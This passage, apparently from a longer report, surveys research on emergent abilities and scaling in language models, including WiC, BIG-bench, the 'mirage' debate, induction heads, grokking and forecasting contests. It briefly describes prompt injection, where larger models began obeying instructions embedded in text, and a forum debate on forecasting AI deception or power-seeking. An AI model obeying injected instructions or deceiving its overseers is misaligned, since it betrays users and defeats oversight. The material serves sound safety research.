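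The thresholds are imprecise. Each is the compute of the first tested model that had the ability, and the true threshold could lie anywhere between that model and the next smaller one. Chinchilla's next smaller relative had used only about a 66th of its compute, and PaLM had only three main sizes. In at least half of the 22 entries that give a threshold, the model named is the largest in its family, so the evidence for the rise is a single model, and there is no larger one to show whether the improvement continued.

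### The Word in Context case

The survey team's best argument against assuming that a flat curve will stay flat was the history of one test, Word in Context (WiC). The model reads two sentences containing the same word and must decide whether the word means the same thing in both. With 32 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set, where random guessing scores 50%. Brown and colleagues could not find a wording that helped.

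Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two passages, and suggested that its design might be the cause. GPT-3 predicts each token only from those before it, so it processes the first passage without access to the second. A bidirectional model, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, doesn't have this restriction. Brown and colleagues thought that building one as large as GPT-3 was a promising direction.

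Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also failed at WiC. Google then tested PaLM, also left-to-right, in 2022. PaLM's score rose significantly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The largest version beat chance with one example in the prompt, so scale had been enough without the change Brown and colleagues had suggested.

However, the threshold depended on how many examples the prompt contained. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results for a left-to-right model almost as large as PaLM, published a few months earlier. It scored 48.6% on WiC with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. The survey's chart used one example. (GPT-3 had also reached about 55% with several examples on the development set, but this disappeared on the test set.)

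PaLM showed that a model can beat chance on WiC without reading in both directions, but it didn't show that Brown and colleagues were wrong about the cause of GPT-3's failure. BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6% after further training on WiC examples. That extra training makes the comparison unfair to GPT-3, but reading in both directions may still make the task much easier.

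The threshold has since fallen a long way. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new test similar to the original, to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth of PaLM's size, scored between 59% and 70% without being given a list of possible meanings.

Zhou and colleagues also think the question is unclear, because it doesn't say how finely to divide a word's meanings. The dataset counts "club" as having one meaning in two sentences that both refer to an organised group, while a model may separate a social club from a decision-making body. Human reviewers found that many of the errors were disagreements of this kind. Supplying a list of possible meanings raised the average score of six models from 67.7% to 71.9%, though such a list also helps in other ways. A low WiC score therefore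 reflects both misunderstood words and differences between the model and the annotators over where to divide meanings.

### BIG-bench and PaLM

The largest body of evidence came from BIG-bench, for which researchers at many institutions contributed more than 200 tasks. Its organisers, Srivastava and colleagues, defined two numbers to describe how a score changes with scale, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formulas:

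linearity = I / (root mean square of the steps)

breakthroughness = I / (root median square of the steps)

The steps are the changes in score from each model to the next larger one. I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and is negative if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest. One huge step greatly increases the mean of the squared steps but barely affects their median, so a task with a single jump gets low linearity and high breakthroughness.

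For example, the eight GPT-3 models' scores on TriviaQA rose from 7.0% to 71.2% in seven steps of between 6 and 14 points. Their linearity is 6.7, close to the maximum of about 7 for seven equal steps, and their breakthroughness is 6.9. On three-digit addition, the last step was 72 points and the typical step was a quarter of a point, so linearity is only 2.9 and breakthroughness is 321.

The second measure, breakthroughness, is sensitive to small changes in the typical step. If that step in addition had been half a point instead of a quarter, a difference of five sums in 2,000, breakthroughness would have halved even though the jump was the same. Both formulas also ignore the distances between models, so the thirteenfold gap between GPT-3's two largest models counts as one step, just like a doubling.

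*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted BIG-bench scores against perplexity, another way of expressing loss (a perplexity of 8 is a loss of 2.08 nats). On six breakthrough tasks, performance rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, while on twelve linear tasks it rose gradually. Across 74 tasks, models of different sizes with the same perplexity had similar accuracy. Loss may therefore indicate when a model will cross a threshold better than size does, at least within one family of models, but only after researchers have found the threshold.

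For *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, two of the researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at their curves. Counting their published lists gives these totals:

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until the largest LaMDA or GPT-3 model | 25 |
| Near chance until a PaLM model | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Got worse | 5 |
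| Too noisy, unrelated to scale, or otherwise unclear | 35 |

By this count, 67 tasks were emergent, which is about a third of the total and just over half of the 125 tasks in the first three rows, where larger models clearly did better. Abrupt gains were evidently common in this collection, although the exact share depends on what two people judged to be "near chance". Some tasks were also very small. One emergent task, on logical arguments, had 32 questions, so luck alone could easily move a score by several points.

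The type of task was a poor predictor of how performance changed with scale. Tasks tagged as analogical reasoning, word meaning or truthfulness were most often emergent, and arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than the researchers expected. Performance improved smoothly on five versions of simple arithmetic, but a modified version was emergent, and no model beat chance on a multi-step version. The researchers classified BIG-bench's version of TruthfulQA as unrelated to scale, although Gopher's result on TruthfulQA is one of the survey's main examples of emergence.

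The researchers called the 45 flat tasks prime candidates for future emergence. Two of them were programming tasks. Google models had already written working Python functions in a study by Austin and colleagues, so a score at chance may reflect the test as much as the model's ability.

### How the thresholds moved

PaLM also provided the best evidence that scale is only one of the causes. The 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 of the 42 tasks in its row. It had used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³) and about half as much as the largest LaMDA model (5.5 × 10²³), both of which had failed at those 14 tasks. The survey team suggested that PaLM's training text was better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into separate digits helped. They could not test these explanations, because retraining models of that size to isolate each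 difference would have cost too much.

Thresholds also differed between model families. On one BIG-bench arithmetic test, scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA. Training on instructions had seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but it was soon found to help an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

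The survey team acknowledged this, writing that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed and that emergence is probably best seen as a function of many correlated variables. They added that some abilities might never appear, or might appear and then stop improving.

A safety policy that requires tests for an ability only above a certain amount of compute relies on that ability continuing to need that much. In the survey's examples, the compute needed fell within months as other researchers improved the data or the training method.

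### Tasks that got worse with scale

In 2022 a group of researchers, several of them at New York University, offered a prize pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many submissions lacked evidence that the failure would matter in the real world. People found the winning tasks easy and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

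Several winning tasks gave an instruction that conflicted with a strongly learned pattern. Memo Trap told models to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder". Other tasks contained an easier problem that a model could mistakenly solve instead of the intended one. When asked to choose whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon, small models guessed, while larger ones recognised that a beagle is a dog but ignored the "not" and chose "dog".

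Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest version of PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores still fell steadily on only four tasks, while they fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. Wei and Kim tentatively suggested that medium-sized models learn to solve the easier, wrong problem, and only large ones learn to ignore it.

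Even after recovering, the larger PaLM models did worse than the small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. GPT-4's results were also mixed. It was nearly perfect on a logic task and an algebra task that many earlier models had failed, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On a task about judging bets, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%.

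Prompting also affected the results. With one solved example in the prompt, PaLM's scores did not decline steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. On the logic task, where every correct answer was "Yes", small models had scored near 100% and large ones near zero. This could reflect little more than a bias towards one word. When the example included its reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered almost every question correctly.

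Trends could also reverse. In one task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models got better at this up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, then got worse because they began to follow the embedded instructions. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and it is a security problem for any program that gives a model text from strangers. Developers who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to solve the problem.

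### Emergent risks

In a short passage on risk, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* argues that if abilities nobody trained for can appear, so can harms. The survey adds that research on emergence encourages people to build larger models, and that developers should therefore watch for any risk that grows with scale, whether or not it appears suddenly.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cited evidence about harms that researchers were measuring at the time. Larger models memorised more of their training text. They could be more biased when a question was ambiguous, but did better on a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. They could also produce more toxic text, though a suitable prompt reduced this. The paper also mentioned possible future risks, including hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content, citing Steinhardt, Ganguli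 and colleagues, and others.

None of the survey's examples of emergence was a dangerous capability in the sense developers now use. Its main table lists arithmetic, exam questions, word meanings, spotting toxic comments and various methods for getting better answers. Nobody had yet plotted how the ability to build a working exploit or help someone make a weapon changed with scale. Predictions that such abilities would arrive abruptly therefore relied on analogy with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the BIG-bench results show how much the shape of the curve can differ even between two arithmetic tests.

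## Why a smooth loss can go with a sudden rise in a test score

Many of the models in the 2022 surveys got steadily better at predicting text while their scores on some tests stayed at chance and then rose sharply. Researchers have found three ways this can happen. A skill may be so rare that learning it hardly changes the average loss. A scoring rule may give no credit for partial progress. Or the network may change what it computes within a short stretch of training. A developer who wants advance warning needs to know which of these is happening, because a finer measurement will reveal progress that a scoring rule hides but can't help before the model has started to improve.

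### Rare skills in an average

A skill that few tokens depend on hardly affects the average loss. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 on one token in 100,000, its loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000022 nats. Two of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 runs could differ by about 0.02 nats by chance, which is 900 times as much. The same improvement would have to affect nearly one token in a hundred to change the average loss by that amount.

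Loss curves are smooth for most of training, so the few visible drops stand out as points where the model may have learned something new. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that similar drops happen often but are hidden by averaging. Its method splits each change in loss into separate directions in the model's parameter space, then groups the examples whose loss changes in the same way. In tests on synthetic arithmetic and English text, the method found groups of examples that a person could recognise as one skill, with breakthroughs that the overall curve did not show.

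Dilution explains why a model's general loss doesn't predict a jump on a particular test, but not the BIG-bench results. There, researchers measured the log-likelihood of the test answers themselves, with no other text to dilute it. That log-likelihood often improved smoothly while the score stayed flat, so for those tasks the explanation has to involve how probabilities become scores.

### The arithmetic of exact match

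Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. A model that gets 22% of digits right scores about 1%, one that gets 43% right scores 8%, and one that gets 93% right scores 80%.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums were close to these at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The score rises by about 72 points in the last step, from 13 to 175 billion. On a chart of p against the logarithm of model size, that step is less steep than the first, because p rises by about 0.13 per doubling, compared with about 0.2 when the size first doubles. The sharp bend in the scores comes from cubing p. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.12 points to the score when p is 0.2 and 2.4 points when p is 0.9.

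Some bends remain after this calculation. For the five smaller GPT-3 models, it gives values of p between 0.11 and 0.20. p rose by only about 0.1 while size grew fiftyfold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and then doubled when size doubled. The smallest models got very few sums right, so their values are rough, but this noise is unlikely to explain such a large change in pace. Either GPT-3 started learning addition faster at around that size, or the assumptions behind the calculation are wrong.

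Several of these assumptions are at least doubtful. Many sums of two three-digit numbers have four digits, and some digits are harder to get right than others. A carry links each digit to the next, so errors tend to occur together. GPT-3's tokenizer also often treats a two- or three-digit number as one token, so the model often doesn't produce digits one at a time. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) avoids the assumption of independence by defining the probability as the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. The chance of completing every step is then exactly the product of these chances, though it is a power of one number only if they are all equal.

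### The "mirage" paper

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this reasoning into a general explanation. They proposed that a model's error on each token falls smoothly with scale, and that researchers create apparent jumps by choosing scoring rules that distort this smooth change. Their mathematical model starts with a power law for the loss per token, which they used only as an illustration:

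loss = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

p = e^(−loss)

chance that all L tokens are right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

Here N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The table shows the result for a five-token answer, assuming the loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Relative model size | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
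|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, while the exact-match score seems to start at zero. On a test with 200 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task. But the exact-match score in this example still takes a thousandfold increase in size to climb from 1.8% to 61%, which looks like a sudden jump only if the models on the chart are also far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues listed three causes: the scoring rule, too few test questions to measure small models, and too few large models.

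They tested the explanation on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, giving two solved examples in each prompt. When they scored answers by how many tokens had to be changed, added or removed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept exact match but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Each additional token in the answer also lowered the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts.

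These results fit the theory well, but OpenAI offered only four of the GPT-3 models to outside users at the time. They had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the experiment did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where addition scores had first risen sharply. With no measurements in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models, the experiment could easily have missed a bend there.

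The researchers then looked at BIG-bench, whose tasks used 39 preferred scoring rules in total. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if most BIG-bench tasks used one of those two rules. The figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of non-emergent tasks that used them.

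They also warned that some jumps may be due to chance, since BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for a few curves to look abrupt by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports a last set of experiments that deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They got a similar effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. A scoring rule is therefore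 enough to produce an apparent jump, but these experiments can't show that one produced any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's institute for AI research, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's limitations section is more cautious, saying that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

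### What the mirage paper left open

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues had already found smooth progress behind flat scores, though they could not use it to predict the jumps. They checked six BIG-bench tasks, three of them multiple-choice. The other three required the model to write out an answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. On these three, the loss curve also had an "elbow", a change in the pace of improvement, at the point of emergence. All-or-nothing scoring can't produce an elbow in the loss. Like the early bend in GPT-3's addition, the elbow suggests that scoring exaggerated a real change in the rate of learning.

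A more practical objection is that people often care about the thresholded score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A developer can use a smoother measure to see that an ability is developing, but someone who needs exact answers will still find one model useless and a slightly larger one useful. Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

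### Why multiple-choice tests need another explanation

On a multiple-choice test the model usually has to give only one letter, so errors can't multiply across tokens. Wei and colleagues raised this objection before the mirage paper came out, since several of their examples were multiple-choice tasks.

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives one wrong option 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each, it answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the right option is the same. So even if that loss falls smoothly, it doesn't determine when the answer will change.

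In a 2024 study of five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the choice of score affects predictability. On a set of school science questions, they checked how closely the probability of the right answer followed training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options and rescaled them to add up to one, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. Averaging over many questions did not restore the lost predictability, because the effects of probability shifting between wrong options don't cancel out.

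A model's loss can also fall because its answers become less confident, even if they are no more accurate. In Wei and colleagues' three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model picks at random between two options and always gives its pick a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the right answer is 2.31 nats. If it instead gives each option 0.5, its loss falls to 0.69, although it still does no better than chance.

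*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about the Brier score, the smoother measure that the mirage paper used for LaMDA's multiple-choice results. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75. One that picks an option at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without choosing the right option any more often. This may account for part of the smoothness of LaMDA's curves.

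Multiple-choice tests also measure whether a model can handle the format. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the question is what colour corn is if corn is yellow, and option A is "yellow". The model has to find the word and then connect it to the letter A, a step called symbol binding. A model that could find every answer but not connect it to its letter would score at chance, and its score could rise suddenly once it learned symbol binding.

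*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) tested symbol binding by putting the options in different orders. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a model with good symbol binding should choose the same answer each time, whatever its letter. Symbol binding varied between models and was strong in Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code. Programs often use a short name or number to refer to something else, so training on them may improve symbol binding.

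Test format can't be the whole explanation either. RACE, the reading test for schoolchildren, and MMLU both present multiple-choice exam questions after some worked examples, but Du and colleagues found that RACE scores improved smoothly from the beginning while MMLU scores stayed at chance for much longer. They suggested that the difference was due to difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage containing the information and MMLU requires the model to have learned it already.

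An average score can also stay flat because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six BIG-bench tasks by difficulty. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it improved. On the easiest, it improved, then got worse, and finally improved steadily. The average barely changes while these trends offset each other, and it can rise quickly once performance improves on both groups. A developer might be able to predict the rise by plotting the groups separately.

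### Sudden changes inside a network

None of these explanations requires an abrupt change inside the model. Researchers have also observed abrupt internal changes, called phase changes, most clearly in small networks that they could analyze in detail.

The best-known example in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets it use information from earlier in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the model reaches another "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Okafor". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

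Repetition is common enough in ordinary writing that this change leaves a small bump in the general loss curve. The bump is an improvement in prediction, so exact-match scoring can't be its cause. Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in very small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together.

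An abrupt change of this kind can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear:

updates = e^13.54 × B^(−0.470) × C^(−0.589)

B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the length of a passage in tokens. The formula gives about 17,800 updates for batches of 16 passages of 64 tokens each, and about 680 for batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The formula's constants are averages over three random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers knew what they were looking for and could watch it appear many times in small models, which is rarely true of a new ability in a frontier model.

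*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found that scores on some easy science tests began to rise above chance after about 1,000 updates, near the point where earlier work had found that induction heads form. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, because a model learns many other things at the same stage.

Grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy that Steinhardt had listed among his changes in kind, is a different sort of sudden change. Power and colleagues described it in small networks trained on arithmetic-like puzzles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues later explained how it happens. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, then identified the method it had learned.

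The network treated numbers as angles around a circle, which start again after a full turn, just as remainders do. Once Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could measure how well the network did using only this circular method, and how much it still relied on memorised answers. Both measures changed gradually, well before the score on new examples jumped. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the circular method while its memorised answers still determined its output, and finally removed most of what it had memorised.

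Even grokking had a smooth progress measure, but Nanda and colleagues could define it only after working out the algorithm the trained network used. Grokking also differs from most jumps in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) points out that grokking begins after training loss has levelled off, whereas in abrupt learning the training loss itself drops suddenly. Du and colleagues add that large language models usually still have more to learn from their training text, though they may already have mastered particular patterns in it.

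### A smooth curve made of jumps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed an explanation for how the overall loss can be smooth even if networks learn some things abruptly. They supposed that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills, which they called quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or doesn't.

Suppose these skills are ranked from most to least often useful, and the skill at rank k matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A network learns the common skills first. Once it has learned the first n, its avoidable loss comes from the remaining skills, whose combined share is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If a network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, avoidable loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent α.

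With α equal to 1, a network that has learned 10 skills has about 6% of its avoidable loss left, and one that has learned 100 has about 0.6%. For language, the measured exponent is closer to 0.08, so learning ten times as many skills would remove only about a sixth of the remaining avoidable loss. If the model is right, much of the remaining loss comes from a very large number of rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with many subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss followed a power law. It is less certain that ordinary language divides into skills this way. In the mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues called the hypothesis very interesting and thought it needed more study.

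The model also explains why some test scores jump while others rise gradually. If a test depends on one skill, the score jumps when the network learns it. If a test needs several skills together, the score jumps when the network learns the last of them. Scores rise gradually on a test that draws on hundreds of skills with different ranks. A forecaster who knew a skill's rank could estimate how large a network would need to be to learn it, but nobody has such a ranking for the abilities that matter to safety.

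### Loss thresholds and random seeds

Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in a model's loss instead of its size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, even when a small model had trained for a long time and a large one only briefly.

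Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of twelve tests rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. For the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They didn't report that check for the word problems, which were scored by exact match, so the scoring method could still explain some of that rise.

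A lab can use the threshold to tell how close a new model is to gaining an ability if an earlier model from the same family has already crossed it. The 2.2-nat figure doesn't apply to another lab's models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. Du and colleagues also warned that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes experiments suggesting that a threshold may not be fixed even within one model family. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in random seed. At many sizes, the copies either added the longer numbers fairly well or mostly failed, with few in between.

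The share of copies that succeeded grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Labs usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't see the gradual change. Suppose the chance that a trained model has a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A lab that trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, and the switch could come after any of the first four sizes.

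The models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed. No copy succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. Successful copies appeared suddenly at that limit, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. A lab relying on a single run at each size would therefore overestimate the size a model needs.

To check whether exact match caused the split, the researchers replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously. The two groups remained. They also found two groups on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

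When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they hadn't learned to give an answer in the required form. At 10%, some still failed while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all scored at about chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%. The copies of the smaller model also fell into groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but not by their ordinary training loss, so two models with almost the same training loss could differ in whether they had the ability at all.

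These results come from small networks and a partly erased model, and retraining a frontier model dozens of times to check them would cost too much. They may not apply to every benchmark, since the PolyPythias runs gave largely stable results across seeds. But they weaken the common safety argument that if one model lacks an ability, another of the same size will lack it too.

"Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns" gives more direct evidence of an internal cause. It reports that abilities appeared sharply, both during training and across model sizes, even when measured by the probability of the correct token. Altering a small set of attention heads in pretrained models could also bring out an ability before it would have appeared naturally. So in at least some cases, a change in a small part of the network accounts for the jump, and most of what the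 ability needs is already in place before it.

### Perez, Nanda, Gwern and Christiano

In September 2022, before most of this work existed, the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda asked in a forum post whether people could see a "sharp left turn" coming, a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. BIG-bench's organisers had found seven tasks on which scores rose sharply while the log-likelihood of the correct answer rose smoothly. Perez and Nanda argued that researchers might use the same method to anticipate deception or power-seeking before a model was capable of either. They later clarified that they meant predicting whether such behaviour would appear, not when.

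Gwern objected that the smooth lines didn't show at what value of the smooth measure someone should have expected each score to jump. He also noted that the post showed smooth lines only for tasks that had jumped. If the lines for tasks that stayed flat looked the same, nobody could use a smooth line to tell which tasks were about to jump. He thought it was also a mistake to infer from a smooth curve that nothing abrupt had happened inside the model, since induction heads were already a counterexample.

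Christiano replied that where a jump occurs should depend on details that people could examine in advance, such as what counts as success, how long the answers are and how much the model's probabilities vary between questions. If a model's tendency towards the right answer grows steadily, its accuracy will rise quickly once that tendency is large compared with the noise. Like janus, he expected success on a task with many steps to rise quickly once each step was reliable enough. He agreed that the post hadn't shown that anyone could predict a jump from such details, and proposed a test in which someone who hadn't seen the large models' scores would try to predict them from the small models and the scoring rule. He expected that person to succeed.

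Later evidence broadly supports Christiano on exact-match tasks. The mirage paper showed that the length of an answer affects the score roughly as the arithmetic predicts. This does not establish that forecasters can use the relationship to predict a new model's score, and their record so far is mixed.

Gwern was right that a rising log-likelihood is not enough to warn of a new ability. Another reader of the post pointed to Wei and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of right and wrong answers had moved together until shortly before accuracy rose. In those tasks, the smooth improvement that was supposed to give warning came partly from the models becoming less overconfident. Comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers would have been more informative, but even that showed little until the ability was starting to appear.

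Later work also supports Gwern's point about hidden changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues found many breakthroughs behind smooth loss curves, and the work on random seeds found jumps that remain under continuous measures. Christiano had allowed for such changes but guessed that there were none behind the BIG-bench jumps. No later experiment has settled whether he was right for all of those tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends separating the two kinds of jump by comparing several model sizes and seeds while controlling the prompts and the models' confidence.

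Perez and Nanda's wider hope is harder to test because deception, unlike an addition problem, has no known correct answer. A low probability can also reflect a poor prompt. Gwern gave the example of a BIG-bench logic task on which PaLM models of every size scored about 50%. When researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, scores rose smoothly with size, from about 45% to nearly 100%. When readers asked what to measure for deception or power-seeking, Perez suggested asking models directly and tracking the probability of worrying answers. One reader doubted that a model's stated desires were the right thing to measure. Nanda still expected phase changes to matter a great deal, but didn't think it was obvious that something as complicated as deception would depend on a single mechanism that could form all at once.

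## Attempts to forecast specific abilities before training

In his 2022 exchange with Gwern, Christiano proposed that someone who had not seen a large model's scores try to predict them from smaller models. Several groups have since tried something similar, and Steinhardt had already been paying people to forecast test scores by any method they liked. Some of these forecasts were made before the result existed, but many more are back-tests, in which researchers hold back scores they already have and check whether a formula fitted to the rest would have predicted them. A back-test is easier to pass because researchers can try several formulas and publish the one that works.

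### Forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions for which a model has to produce its own answer. The forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for $5,000 on each benchmark. The table compares their predictions with what happened in the first two years.

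| Benchmark and date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% |

The forecasters gave probabilities for a range of scores, and both 2022 results fell far out in the tails. They did better on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress on recognising actions in video and slightly overestimating it on classifying images altered to fool the system. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that he had thought the MATH forecasts too optimistic. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

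Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that this might explain why his MMLU prediction was wrong, but that his MATH prediction would almost certainly have been wrong anyway.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Google published it on the day the forecasts closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic if the contest had ended a day earlier.

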